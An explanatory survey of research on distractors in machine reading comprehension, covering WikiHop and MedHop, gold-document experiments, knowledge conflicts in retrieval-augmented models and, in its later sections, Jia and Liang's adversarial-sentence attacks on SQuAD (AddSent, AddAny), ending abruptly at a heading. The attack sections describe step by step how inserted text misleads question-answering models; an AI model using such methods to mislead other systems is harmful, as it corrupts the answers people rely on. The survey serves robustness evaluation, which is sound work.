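# How irrelevant documents that mention plausible wrong answers mislead question-answering models

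## The task, and what counts as a distractor

In machine reading comprehension, a program must answer a question from a given text. A typical question asks which country the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai are in. The Wikipedia article on the gardens says they are in Mumbai and overlook the Arabian Sea, but doesn't name the country. The article on Mumbai describes it as the most populous city in India. A third article, on the Arabian Sea, places Pakistan and Iran to its north, Somalia to its west and India to its east. A person combines the first two articles and answers India. A program that has only learned to look for a country near familiar words may answer Pakistan. Such errors have persisted through several generations of models. *EXCISE* (2026) found that nine open language models scored 19 to 32 percentage points lower on medical exam questions when the text contained one misleading sentence.

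The gardens example comes from WikiHop, a dataset presented in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*. Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017) built it from Wikipedia articles and the fact database Wikidata. Its questions are multi-hop, meaning that the answer requires combining facts from two or more documents. The gold documents are the ones that contain the needed evidence, here the articles on the gardens and on Mumbai. The reader is the program that takes the question and documents and produces an answer. A candidate is any expression in the documents that the reader could give as the answer.

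A candidate is type-consistent when it is the kind of thing the question asks for, whether right or wrong. For a question about a country, Welbl and colleagues counted every entity that fills the "country" slot in some recorded fact. They started from the article on the gardens, followed hyperlinks through at most three documents, and kept the chains that ended in a type-consistent candidate. A training question has about 14 documents and 20 candidates on average. They included wrong countries on purpose, because a reader could otherwise find the answer by looking for the only country in the text.

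Two scores for answers recur in this literature. Both come from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a dataset of 107,785 questions, each about a single Wikipedia paragraph. Every answer is a span, a continuous stretch of the paragraph. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for words shared with the reference. If the reference is "monsoon trough" and a model returns "movement of the monsoon trough", exact match is zero. Not counting "the", two of the model's four words are in the reference (precision 0.5) and no reference word is missing (recall 1), so F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.67. Humans reached 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the test set, and most of their mismatches came from including or omitting inessential words like these.

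### How a span reader picks an answer

Welbl and colleagues tested two neural readers, BiDAF and FastQA. Both estimate how likely the answer is to start or end at each word of the text, then use those estimates to choose the span they return.

Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016) introduced BiDAF, a model with six layers, in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*. The first two layers turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers, using its spelling and a table of pre-trained word vectors. The third runs a recurrent network over the text in both directions, so that the vector for "India" also reflects the words around it. The fourth, the attention layer, computes a similarity score for every pair of a text word and a question word. It gives each text word a weighted average of the question's vectors, with most weight on the question words it matches best. It also averages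 the text's vectors, with most weight on the text words that best match any question word. The fifth layer passes the combined vectors through another recurrent network. The sixth assigns each position a start probability and an end probability, and the model returns the span whose start and end probabilities have the largest product.

The attention weights and the probabilities both come from softmax, a function that turns raw scores, or logits, into positive numbers that sum to one:

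pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of option i, and the sum runs over all options. If the only options are India, with a logit of 3, and Pakistan, with a logit of 2, India gets 73% of the probability. Adding Iran and Somalia, each with a logit of 2, lowers India's probability to 48%, even though its logit is still 3. The reader picks the option with the highest logit, so it would still answer India unless another option's logit exceeded India's.

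FastQA (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017, *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*) is simpler because it leaves out the word-by-word comparison of text and question. Instead, it attaches two numbers to each word of the text. One marks whether the word occurs in the question, and the other is a graded version that favours question words that are rare in the text. A recurrent network encodes the result. The model then scores the start positions, keeps the best few, scores possible ends for each and returns the best start and end pair. On SQuAD it did as well as BiDAF, with 68.4% exact match against 68.0%.

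That result is less encouraging than it looks, because Weissenborn and colleagues designed FastQA around a shortcut, which is to choose a span of the type the question asks for with many of the question's words nearby. They checked a sample of its answers by hand and judged that the shortcut covered about 44 of 50 correct answers and accounted for about 35 of 55 errors. One of the errors they print is on a question about the date of Fresno's record low temperature, where the passage also contains the date of the record high. The samples are small and the designers sorted the answers themselves, but a model that works this way can easily mistake a second candidate of the right type in a similar sentence for the answer.

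WikiHop supplies many plausible wrong answers. BiDAF and FastQA expect a single passage, so Welbl and colleagues joined each question's documents in random order into one long text. The models did not use the list of candidate answers. They chose from the whole text, using a single softmax that covered every word of the Arabian Sea article as well as every word of the article on Mumbai. Both models were far more accurate when given only the gold documents.

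### Language models that answer from retrieved passages

Newer systems mostly use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers with retrieved passages in its prompt. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) describe the usual arrangement in *The Power of Noise*. A retriever turns the question and every passage in a large collection into vectors, scores each passage by the dot product of its vector with the question's, and passes on the highest-scoring passages. Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders them by estimated relevance. The language model then takes the instructions, passages and question as one string and generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax over the whole vocabulary gives the probability of each possible next token, given everything before it.

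Attention heads in the model carry information from one position in the text to another. When the model is about to answer, each head assigns weights to the earlier positions, again using softmax, and adds a weighted mix of their information to the model's computation. The weights sum to one, so any weight on "Pakistan" leaves less for the other words.

Unlike BiDAF, a language model can answer "India" when no passage contains the word, because it may have learned the fact in training. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this parametric knowledge from contextual knowledge, which comes from the passage. Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer throughout the gold passage with another entity. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the reader still answered "Germany". A reader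 trained on news questions gave the original answer in up to 75% of such cases. A correct answer when a distractor is present is therefore weak evidence of good reading, since the reader may have ignored the passages.

A plausible wrong answer can also appear in the same document as the correct one. In one example from the study by Cuconasu and colleagues, the question is who owned the Millennium Falcon before Han Solo. The only passage provided says that Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian, but the model answered Han Solo instead of Calrissian.

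### Five kinds of context

Researchers have used "irrelevant" for almost any text that lacks the answer. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, object that the word is too broad. Neither "Japan is in Asia" nor "Messi is a football player" helps answer which continent Greece is on, but only the first mentions a continent. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, distinguish five kinds of context, using "The capital of Germany is" as the text to complete.

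| Kind of context | Example | City it contains | Distractor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | Berlin | No, it is evidence |
| Counterfactual | The capital of Germany is Munich. | Munich | No, it contradicts the answer |
| Same relation, other entity | The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Yes |
| Unrelated sentence | Computers are useful. | None | Yes |
| Random token | Calculator. | None | Yes, though chiefly a control |

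A distractor is a document or sentence that neither supports nor contradicts the correct answer but may mislead the model. A counterfactual passage asserts a false answer to the question itself. A model that repeats this false answer has followed a text that was wrong, whereas a model misled by a distractor has made its own mistake, because nothing in the prompt supports its answer. Usage varies, however. Niu and colleagues call a false statement about another entity counterfactual, such as "bananas are green" before a question about mangoes, but under the definitions here it is a distractor.

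The wording is "may mislead" because a distractor can also help. Niu and colleagues gave a Llama model the prompt "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its most likely continuations included "love" and "football". Adding a sentence about Russia's language before the prompt made the model more likely to answer "Spanish".

Distractors also differ in how closely they resemble the question. A hard negative is a distractor that a search system ranks highly, or that someone has written to look like a match. Engineers first collected such passages to train retrievers, and *MUDDLE* (2026) uses them to test whether a model can find the one relevant document among look-alikes. Lee, Jo and colleagues generated theirs for *Lost in the Noise* (2026) by prompting a language model with each test question. Cuconasu and colleagues give the example of a passage on the colour of Joséphine's horse,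 paired with a question about the colour of Napoleon's. The passage contains a type-consistent candidate and also shares much of the question's wording, so if a model answers wrongly, we can't tell which of the two misled it.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) add in *The Distracting Effect* that a hard negative is by definition hard for the ranking system, but may not be hard for the model that answers. Some of the passages they generated are almost counterfactual. One type contains a wrong answer with a disclaimer, for instance that the pyramids "may have been built" in a certain way, and another mentions a wrong answer only to deny it. Both still count as distractors because neither asserts the wrong answer.

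### Whether the original answer still stands

A model's wrong answer counts as an error only if a careful human, given the same text, would still give the original answer. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, made this an explicit condition. They added sentences to SQuAD paragraphs, such as one about a quarterback named Jeff Dean in "Champ Bowl XXXIV" for a question about Super Bowl XXXIII, and had crowdworkers discard any that contradicted the correct answer. Human F1 still fell from 92.6% to 89.2% when a paragraph contained one randomly chosen approved sentence.

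Later studies check their distractors in other ways. Amiraz and colleagues exclude any passage that contains the reference answer or from which a separate model can infer it. For *EXCISE*, two doctoral students in geriatric epidemiology reviewed 100 sampled questions, and neither found a distractor that changed the correct answer. This suggests such distractors are rare, but if 3% of questions had one, a sample of 100 would still include none about one time in twenty.

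WikiHop is less clear-cut because its documents were selected automatically. Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 questions and found that the documents plausibly supported more than one candidate answer in 26 of them. For example, both Suffolk and England are candidates when the question asks which administrative entity West Suffolk belongs to. Welbl and colleagues therefore also report results on a subset of questions for which most annotators agreed that the answer follows from the documents and requires more than one of them.

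Even the Arabian Sea article contains a little evidence. The gardens have sunset views over that sea, so they are on its eastern side, which is where India is, according to the article. Few people would reason this way, but they would reach the right country if they did. Whether a document is a distractor or weak evidence is sometimes a matter of judgement.

### What the experiments have to separate

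If a model answers correctly from the gold documents but wrongly from the full set, the extra text may be harmful whatever its content. If the content does matter, the harm may come from the type of candidate answer it mentions.

Extra text makes the input longer, and length alone can lower accuracy. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, padded multiple-choice problems with unrelated essays to 30,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, yet its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Adding 30,000 tokens of blank space lowered accuracy on these problems by 67.6 points for Claude 3.5 and one point for GPT-4o. A WikiHop question comes with only about 1,400 tokens of documents on average, so length is less likely to explain errors there than in a prompt with hundreds of retrieved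 passages.

Cuconasu and colleagues reported that random documents instead raised accuracy by up to 35%. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) repeated the test with other models and settings and found no gain for several modern instruction-tuned models. An experiment on distractors therefore needs to compare them with neutral text of the same length, on the same model.

The effect of answer type is harder to isolate. Rajpurkar and colleagues saw an early hint that it matters when a simple statistical reader scored 72.1% F1 on questions about dates and 55.4% on questions about locations, while humans scored about 94% on both. They attributed the gap partly to the number of plausible candidates, since a paragraph usually has few dates. But most date answers are also single tokens, which makes them easier to extract.

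A cleaner test would keep the sentence and change only the candidate's type. Longpre and colleagues made such pairs, although they altered gold passages instead of adding distractors. In a passage about the gates of heaven, they replaced Saint Peter with another person, the designer Mary Quant, or with something of a different type, the United Nations. In the samples they graded, 84% of same-type replacements read fluently, compared with 16% of different-type replacements. A reader might pass over the United Nations because the question asks for a person, or because the sentence no longer makes sense.

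## Removing the irrelevant documents: WikiHop and MedHop

One way to measure the harm from distractors is to remove them and see how much accuracy rises. Welbl and colleagues did this on WikiHop and on MedHop, a smaller dataset about drugs that they built in much the same way. The test was possible because they had built the data from chains of documents, so they knew which documents led to the correct answer for every question.

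### How each wrong answer came with its own documents

Both datasets are built from recorded facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, India). Each question consists of the subject and the relation, and the object is the answer.

Welbl and colleagues then linked documents and entities in a graph. In WikiHop, an article links to every entity it mentions, and an entity links to the article about it, so moving through the graph is like clicking from one Wikipedia page to the next. A search starts at the question's subject and works outwards, nearest documents first. Its possible end points are the type-consistent entities, such as India and Pakistan. Each one it reaches becomes a candidate answer, and the documents along the way become the question's text. If the search doesn't reach the correct answer, the dataset excludes the question.

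A wrong candidate therefore comes with a chain of documents connecting it to the subject. The Arabian Sea article is in the text because the gardens overlook that sea, which probably makes it a harder distractor than an article about an unconnected country.

If the database records a second true object for the same subject and relation, the search skips it, so only one candidate counts as correct. This assumes the database is complete, since a true answer missing from it would count as wrong. WikiHop also leaves out questions that can be answered from the subject's article, and it uses only the first paragraph of each article.

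Every MedHop question asks which drug interacts with a given drug. The facts come from DrugBank, a database of drugs, and the documents are abstracts of medical research papers. Proteins link the documents in each chain. In one example, the given drug is leuprolide. One abstract reports that a certain protein blocks an effect of leuprolide, and another describes the drug triptorelin as a "superagonist" of that protein, so triptorelin is the answer. A third abstract mentions urofollitropin together with a receptor that also appears in the leuprolide abstract. Urofollitropin is a plausible wrong answer because it is a drug and has this link to leuprolide, but nothing in the text suggests that the two interact.

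The averages in this table are for the training questions.

| | WikiHop | MedHop |
|---|---|---|
| Questions (training / development / test) | 43,738 / 5,129 / 2,451 | 1,620 / 342 / 546 |
| Relations asked about | 277 | 1 |
| Candidates per question | 19.8 | 8.9 |
| Documents per question | 13.7 | 36.4 |
| Tokens per document | 100 | 254 |

### Shortcuts in the data, and masking

In a dataset built this way, the choice of documents can reveal the answer. In the first version of WikiHop, if the article on London was among the documents, the answer was likely to be the United Kingdom, whatever the question. Welbl and colleagues measured this with a rule that ignores the text. For each document and candidate, it counts the training questions in which the document appeared and the candidate was correct, then picks the candidate with the highest count. Its accuracy was 74.6%. The researchers then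 discarded every question containing a document-candidate pair with a count above 20, which cut the rule's accuracy to 36.7% and the training set from 527,773 questions to 43,738. They also left out articles about the United States and limited any single answer to 0.1% of the dataset.

Some shortcuts remained, such as always choosing the candidate that was most often correct for the same relation in training. This rule scores 38.8% on WikiHop, not far below BiDAF. On MedHop, which was too small to filter, it scores 58.4%, higher than both BiDAF and FastQA.

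For this reason, Welbl and colleagues also made a masked version of each dataset, which replaces every candidate, wherever it occurs, with one of 100 arbitrary placeholders. India might be placeholder 7 throughout one question's documents and placeholder 52 in the next question's, so a model can't benefit from having learned that India is often the answer and has to judge each candidate by the words around it. The accuracy of the most-often-correct rule falls to 12.0% on masked WikiHop and 10.4% on masked MedHop, about as good as guessing.

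Masking also makes part of the task easier, because it marks which expressions are candidates and shrinks each one to a single token. A model reading masked text therefore cannot lose credit by returning only part of a name, such as "Republic of China" for "People's Republic of China". Masking WikiHop raises BiDAF's accuracy from 42.9% to 54.5%. In MedHop, where the drug names were already single-word codes, masking lowers BiDAF's accuracy from 47.8% to 33.7%.

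### Accuracy with only the gold documents

In the gold-chain setting, the model receives only the documents on the path from the subject to the correct answer, at most three for WikiHop. The table shows percent accuracy on the test questions, with results for the validated subset in parentheses. The last column shows the gain on the full test set.

| Dataset | Reader | All documents | Gold documents only | Gain in points |
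|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiHop | BiDAF | 42.9 (49.7) | 57.9 (63.4) | 15.0 |
| WikiHop, masked | BiDAF | 54.5 (59.8) | 81.2 (85.7) | 26.7 |
| WikiHop | FastQA | 25.7 (27.2) | 44.5 (53.5) | 18.8 |
| WikiHop, masked | FastQA | 35.8 (38.0) | 65.3 (70.0) | 29.5 |
| MedHop | BiDAF | 47.8 (61.2) | 86.4 (89.8) | 38.6 |
| MedHop, masked | BiDAF | 33.7 (42.9) | 99.3 (100.0) | 65.6 |
| MedHop | FastQA | 23.1 (24.5) | 54.6 (59.2) | 31.5 |
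| MedHop, masked | FastQA | 31.3 (30.6) | 51.8 (55.1) | 20.5 |

Removing the irrelevant documents raises every score, by at least 15 points on the full test sets. With 2,451 test questions, the margin of error on a WikiHop score is about two points, so chance can't explain the gains. The gains are about as large on the validated questions, which suggests that faulty questions don't explain them either.

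A human annotator who read all the documents answered 74 of 100 WikiHop questions correctly, and 85 of 100 from a validated set. Masked BiDAF reaches the same level only when the irrelevant documents are removed, and it also has the advantage of seeing the candidate answers marked.

Welbl and colleagues concluded that the way these models select an answer is "not robust to the introduction of unrelated documents with type-consistent candidates". They named selecting relevant documents as the most promising direction for future work, and a series of document selectors followed.

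### What else changed when the documents went

The experiment shows that the irrelevant documents greatly reduce these models' accuracy. It is weaker evidence about why, because removing documents changes several things at once.

Removing the irrelevant documents also shortens the input, from about 1,400 tokens to perhaps 300 for a WikiHop question and by far more for a MedHop question. Welbl and colleagues capped BiDAF's input at 8,192 tokens to fit the model into memory, but an average MedHop question comes with about 9,200 tokens of text. For many questions, BiDAF could not have read everything, and the missing part may have held the evidence. FastQA had no such cap and still gained 31.5 points on unmasked MedHop, so truncation can't fully explain the gains.

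Removing documents also removes candidates, which makes a guess more likely to be right. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model works out the answers to some questions and guesses among the candidates for the rest. A random guess on masked WikiHop is right 12.2% of the time, so BiDAF's accuracy of 54.5% would mean that it works out 48% of the answers and guesses the other 52%. With only the gold documents, it could work out the same 48% and still reach 81.2% if its guesses were right 64% of the time, which is about what one would expect if most chains mentioned only one or two candidates.

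Some chains leave only one candidate, as in the gardens example, where the gold documents mention no country except India. Others leave several. One question asks for the sport of Raik Dittrich, a retired East German athlete, and the second gold document lists his club's sports as biathlon, bobsleigh, luge, mountain biking and skeleton. Welbl and colleagues don't report how many candidates the average chain contains, or how often a guess would succeed in the gold-chain setting, so a higher chance level could account for much of the gain.

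In that case the distractors would still cause wrong answers, but only by adding options for a model that was already guessing. The gold-chain scores cannot distinguish this from distractors drawing a model away from an answer it would otherwise have found.

The 99.3% on masked MedHop is the clearest case. Medical abstracts in this dataset tend to discuss a single candidate drug, so the gold documents often contain just one placeholder. Welbl and colleagues explain the score by saying that models can learn what a placeholder looks like. A model that does this need not understand anything about drugs or proteins. Oddly, FastQA reached only 51.8% under the same conditions, so not every model learned to do this.

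Ambiguous questions may also add to the gain. If the documents removed from the West Suffolk question are the ones that support England, a reader that would have given that defensible answer now gives the one that counts as correct. The validated subset doesn't fully guard against this, because its annotators judged whether the proposed answer followed from the gold documents without seeing the documents that might have supported a rival answer.

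The masked results are still a better guide than the unmasked ones to how models handle rival candidates, because a model can fail on unmasked text in many other ways. In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) trained BiDAF++, a stronger successor of BiDAF, to extract answers from unmasked WikiHop, and it gave exactly the right words for 24.2% of the development questions. When they let a model trained this way choose only among stretches of text that matched a listed candidate, it scored 59.9%, so much of the error had come from returning text that was not a candidate. On masked WikiHop, where such errors should be rare, removing the irrelevant documents raised BiDAF's score by 26.7 points, compared with 15.0 on the unmasked version. We would expect this difference if rival candidates were the main problem, although a model that had merely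 learned to spot a lone placeholder would produce the same pattern.

Finally, both readers were weak even for their time. To save memory, Welbl and colleagues ran BiDAF with vectors of only 20 numbers in its hidden layers. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2018) point out this limitation in *Question Answering by Reasoning Across Documents with Graph Convolutional Networks*. A larger model might have performed better with the full set of documents.

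### Keeping the rivals and removing the rest

A second experiment is nearly the reverse of the first. To test whether the models combine documents at all, Welbl and colleagues removed every document that mentions no candidate answer. In the gardens example, this removes the article on the gardens, which names no country, but keeps the articles on Mumbai and the Arabian Sea. The text becomes shorter, but all the wrong candidates are still in it. They ran this test on the masked datasets, and the table again gives the validated results in parentheses.

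| Reader | WikiHop, all documents | WikiHop, only documents with candidates | MedHop, all documents | MedHop, only documents with candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 54.5 (59.8) | 44.6 (57.7) | 33.7 (42.9) | 30.4 (36.7) |
| FastQA | 35.8 (38.0) | 38.0 (41.2) | 31.3 (30.6) | 28.6 (24.5) |

Shortening the text while keeping every rival answer lowered BiDAF's score on WikiHop by 9.9 points and raised FastQA's by 2.2. If length were the main reason for the errors, BiDAF should have improved too. The shortened text is clearly no substitute for the gold documents.

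But this test doesn't isolate the effect of the rivals, because it removed evidence along with the irrelevant text. The article on the gardens is the gold document that says where they are. BiDAF may have gained a little from the shorter text but lost more from the missing link. FastQA seems to have made little use of such links, so losing them would have hurt it less. Its small gain may come from the shorter text or may be noise.

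Welbl and colleagues take BiDAF's drop as proof that it combines information across documents, but the results on the validated questions fit this interpretation poorly. Annotators had marked those questions as needing more than one document, so losing a linking document should lower BiDAF's score most on them, yet it lost only 2.1 points. The MedHop results add little. A score on 546 questions has a margin of error of about four points, more than either reader lost, and the validated subset probably contains just 49 questions, since all its scores are multiples of 1/49.

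A better test would keep the gold documents and fill the text to its original length with passages that mention no country when the answer is a country. WikiHop isn't suited to this because the search that built it selected documents that lead to candidate answers. For the same reason, WikiHop can't be used to test whether a wrong country misleads a model more than a wrong person or date would.

Comparing accuracy across questions provides some weaker evidence. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension across Multiple Documents by Reasoning over Heterogeneous Graphs*, plotted their reader's accuracy against the number of documents. It correctly answered about 80% of the questions with five documents, compared with 68.1% of all development questions. Accuracy fell as the number of documents grew, and also as the number of candidates rose towards 20. Questions with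 many documents tend to have many candidates too, and they may be harder in other respects, so these curves have the same weakness as the gold-chain test. They do show that a reader much better than BiDAF still did worse on questions with more documents or candidates.

### Later scores on WikiHop

Accuracy on the full set of documents almost doubled in the three years after the dataset appeared. These results are dated, since all these readers are far weaker than current language models.

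Dhingra, Jin and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Models for Reasoning over Multiple Mentions using Coreference*, connected mentions of the same entity so that a recurrent network could carry information from one to the next. De Cao and colleagues built a graph whose nodes were mentions of the candidates and of the question's subject, and passed information between nodes that shared a document or a name. Tu and colleagues added nodes for whole documents and for the candidates themselves. Chen, Lin and Durrett (2019), in *Multi-hop Question Answering via Reasoning Chains*, extracted a short chain of sentences and gave only those to BERT, a pre-trained transformer. *Longformer* (2020) and *Big Bird* (2020) presented transformers designed for long inputs, which could read the full set of documents for most questions.

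| Reader | Year | Accuracy on the WikiHop test set |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 2017 | 42.9% |
| Dhingra and colleagues | 2018 | 59.3% |
| De Cao and colleagues | 2018 | 67.6% |
| Tu and colleagues | 2019 | 70.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | 2019 | 76.5% |
| *Longformer* | 2020 | 81.9% |
| *Big Bird* | 2020 | 82.3% |

The first jump in this table, from 42.9% to 59.3%, occurred because BiDAF had to find the answer anywhere in the text, while the later readers chose from the list of candidates. Dhingra and colleagues attribute their lead over BiDAF to this difference. Removing their new component lowered their reader's score on the development set only from 56.0% to 54.9%. The table is therefore not a record of readers learning to ignore distractors.

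Chen and Durrett trained a reader that sees only the question and the candidates, without any documents, and it scored 59.7% on the development set. One reason is that WikiHop's candidates are only loosely matched by type, because the matching depends on a database that contains odd entries. For a question about the employer of a person named Navarro, only one of the candidates shown, the National Autonomous University of Mexico, could be an employer. The candidates for the record label of the song "Get Ready" include "rock music" and "record label". A question with 20 candidates may therefore have only a few plausible answers, and a reader that has learned what an employer or a label is can dismiss the rest without the documents.

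The gains of the graph networks also do not come mainly from following chains of documents. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Multihop Reasoning*, Staliūnaitė, Gorinski and Iacobacci (2022) rebuilt two such readers, designed a third, and tested each with and without the layers that pass information through the graph. The readers scored between 64.6% and 67.0% on the development set with those layers, and between 62.3% and 64.3% without them. Even the scores without the layers are only a few points above that of the reader that had no documents.

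Masked WikiHop is a fairer measure of progress because models can't use names as clues. De Cao and colleagues scored 70.5% on the masked development set, compared with BiDAF's 54.5% on the masked test set. This suggests that models did get better at using context to tell the right candidate from its rivals, though they remained well short of the 81.2% that BiDAF had reached on gold documents. Most later work reported only unmasked scores.

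In 2019 a combination of 15 models by Tu and colleagues scored 74.3%, which they describe as 0.2 points above human performance. The comparison means little because the human score of 74% comes from one annotator and 100 questions, so its margin of error is nearly nine points. The 0.2-point gap implies a human score of 74.1%, but in the original paper that figure is the share of questions whose answer a human could infer from the documents.

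Models improved less on MedHop. Jiang, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *Explore, Propose, and Assemble*, reached 60.3%, the best result at the time but less than two points above always picking the most frequent answer. On the masked version they scored 41.6%, compared with 33.7% for BiDAF. More recent work has tended not to use MedHop. Candussio (2026), in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, uses WikiHop to test whether language models can correct their own answers, but excludes MedHop because it covers few topics and its answers are codes.

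The gold-chain test seems never to have been repeated on WikiHop with a stronger reader, so it is unclear how much of the gap between full and gold documents these later systems closed. Jiang and colleagues tested a related skill, which was whether their system's document selector could find the documents that people had marked as necessary for 100 development questions. Its first choice matched a human-marked chain for 44.9% of the questions, and one of its first five choices did so for 90.8%. Chen and colleagues compared human-marked evidence with their own selections on another dataset, HotpotQA, where their reader scored 75.4% F1 on the marked sentences and 70.3% on the sentences from its five best chains.

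## Inserting one misleading sentence: the SQuAD attacks

Removing documents from WikiHop changed both the length of the text and the number of candidate answers. Jia and Liang ran a more controlled experiment on SQuAD. They kept the question, the original paragraph and the correct answer, and added one sentence to the end of the paragraph, which made the text only slightly longer. If a model answered correctly without the added sentence and incorrectly with it, the sentence must be the cause.

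Jia and Liang tested question-answering models for a weakness they call overstability, in which a model's answer doesn't change when the meaning of the text does. Image classifiers tend to have the opposite problem, since a change to the pixels that no human would notice can change their output. The sentence "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" doesn't answer the question of where Tesla moved in 1880, but a model may answer "Chicago" because most of the words match.

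### How AddSent writes its sentence

Their main method, AddSent, has four steps. One of their examples is the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. AddSent changes the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with the nearest word in a table of word vectors. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". If no word changes, AddSent leaves the paragraph as it was.
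2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the correct one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, mostly from software that labels names and parts of speech, and chose one fake answer for each. For a person, the fake answer is always "Jeff Dean". The software recognised the correct answer to the ABC question only as a proper noun, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. About 50 grammar rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
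4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer. AddSent then runs the reader on every approved version and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

The second step supplies a wrong answer of the right type, but the types are broad. Central Park matches because it is a proper noun, even though it is clearly not part of a television company. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) reprints an AddSent sentence about a prime minister "of the country of Chicago". A reader who distinguished types more finely could reject such answers without understanding the rest of the sentence.

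Jia and Liang also tested three variants. AddOneSent adds a randomly chosen approved sentence, without running the reader. AddAny adds ten words that need not form a sentence. It starts with random common words and repeatedly swaps them for other common words or words from the question, keeping the swaps that most reduce the reader's expected F1. AddCommon runs the same search with only common words.

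### Sixteen readers and one extra sentence

The table shows F1 on 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set. Match-LSTM is another span reader from the same period as BiDAF. Jia and Liang ran AddAny and AddCommon only on versions of these two models.

| | Original paragraph | AddSent | AddOneSent | AddAny | AddCommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 | 4.8 | 41.7 |
| Match-LSTM | 71.4 | 27.3 | 39.0 | 7.6 | 38.9 |
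| Average of 16 readers | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 | – | – |
| Humans | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 | – | – |

AddOneSent gives the fairest comparison between models, which lost 28.8 points on average, and people, who lost 3.4. People lost more on AddSent, mostly because of how it is scored. AddSent counts the worst result over up to five versions of a paragraph, and different people answered each version, so a careless mistake by any of them lowers the score. Only 27.3% of the new human errors on AddSent came from the added sentence.

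A high score on ordinary SQuAD gave models little protection against these attacks. A combination of several BiDAF models fell from 80.0 to 34.2 on AddSent, while the Dynamic Chunk Reader, one of the weakest of the sixteen models on ordinary SQuAD, fell from 69.3 to 37.8.

The averages probably understate the harm, because some questions had no approved sentence and kept their original paragraph. TensorFlow's *squad_adversarial* page lists 1,787 items in the AddOneSent file, which includes unaltered paragraphs. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (Chen and Tanrikulu, 2024) found a distracting sentence in 728 of them. If about a quarter of the 1,000 questions had no such sentence, and those questions were of average difficulty, the models' average F1 on the rest fell to about 37 rather than 46.6.

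Jia and Liang then looked at the questions that BiDAF and Match-LSTM had answered exactly right before AddSent and got wrong afterwards. In 96.6% of these cases, the wrong answer was a span from the added sentence. This shows that distractors draw models away from correct answers on SQuAD, which the gold-chain test on WikiHop could not establish. BiDAF sometimes returned a span of more than 29 words, longer than any correct answer in the development set. It chooses the start and end of an answer separately, so it can place the end in the added sentence and the start in the original text.

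Flaws in the added sentences can't explain much of this. Jia and Liang checked 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's errors by hand and found only one added sentence that contradicted the correct answer. In that sentence, "Islamic" had replaced "Muslim".

### Matching by type and keyword

The shortcut built into FastQA, matching by type and keyword, would explain these errors. Weissenborn and colleagues also built a reader that relies almost entirely on this shortcut. It scores every span of up to ten words by adding two numbers. One measures how well the span fits the answer type indicated by words such as "who" or "what year", and the other measures how many of the question's words occur within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side of the span.

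This simple reader scored 56.2% F1 on SQuAD's development set, compared with 76.3% for FastQA. An example from the paper shows why it does so well. The question asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church, and the passage gives dates for two palaces and the church. All three dates are the right type of answer, but only one appears next to the words "St. Kazimierz Church".

AddSent makes the same procedure fail. In the inserted sentence, "Central Park" has roughly the right type and is close to "division", "handles", "television" and "distribution", all words from the question. The sentence with the real answer may contain fewer of these words, because the annotator could have paraphrased that sentence when writing the question.

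Two of Jia and Liang's findings support this explanation. First, models more often still answered correctly after the sentence was added if the original paragraph repeated a phrase from the question. Of the questions the BiDAF combination still answered correctly, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. Second, models did better on short questions. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of those the BiDAF combination still answered correctly, but only 11.8% of those it now got wrong. AddSent may change only one or two words of a question, which leaves most of a long question intact but can make the added sentence look irrelevant to a short one.

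AddAny and AddCommon test word overlap more directly. They use the same search and the same number of words, and the only difference is that AddAny can use words from the question. Across two versions each of BiDAF and Match-LSTM, average F1 was 6.7 with AddAny and 46.1 with AddCommon. Neither method deliberately inserts a fake answer, so overlap with the question can greatly reduce F1 without one.

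But even AddCommon, with neither a planned rival answer nor deliberate overlap, lowered F1 by about 30 points. The search may run a reader thousands of times per question, so it can find quirks of that reader. AddAny's word sequences transferred poorly between readers. Match-LSTM scored 58.4 F1 on sequences chosen against BiDAF, compared with 7.6 on sequences chosen against Match-LSTM itself. AddSent's sentences transferred much better, with corresponding scores of 32.7 and 27.3, which suggests that AddSent exploits a weakness the two readers share.

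### Predicting which sentences will work

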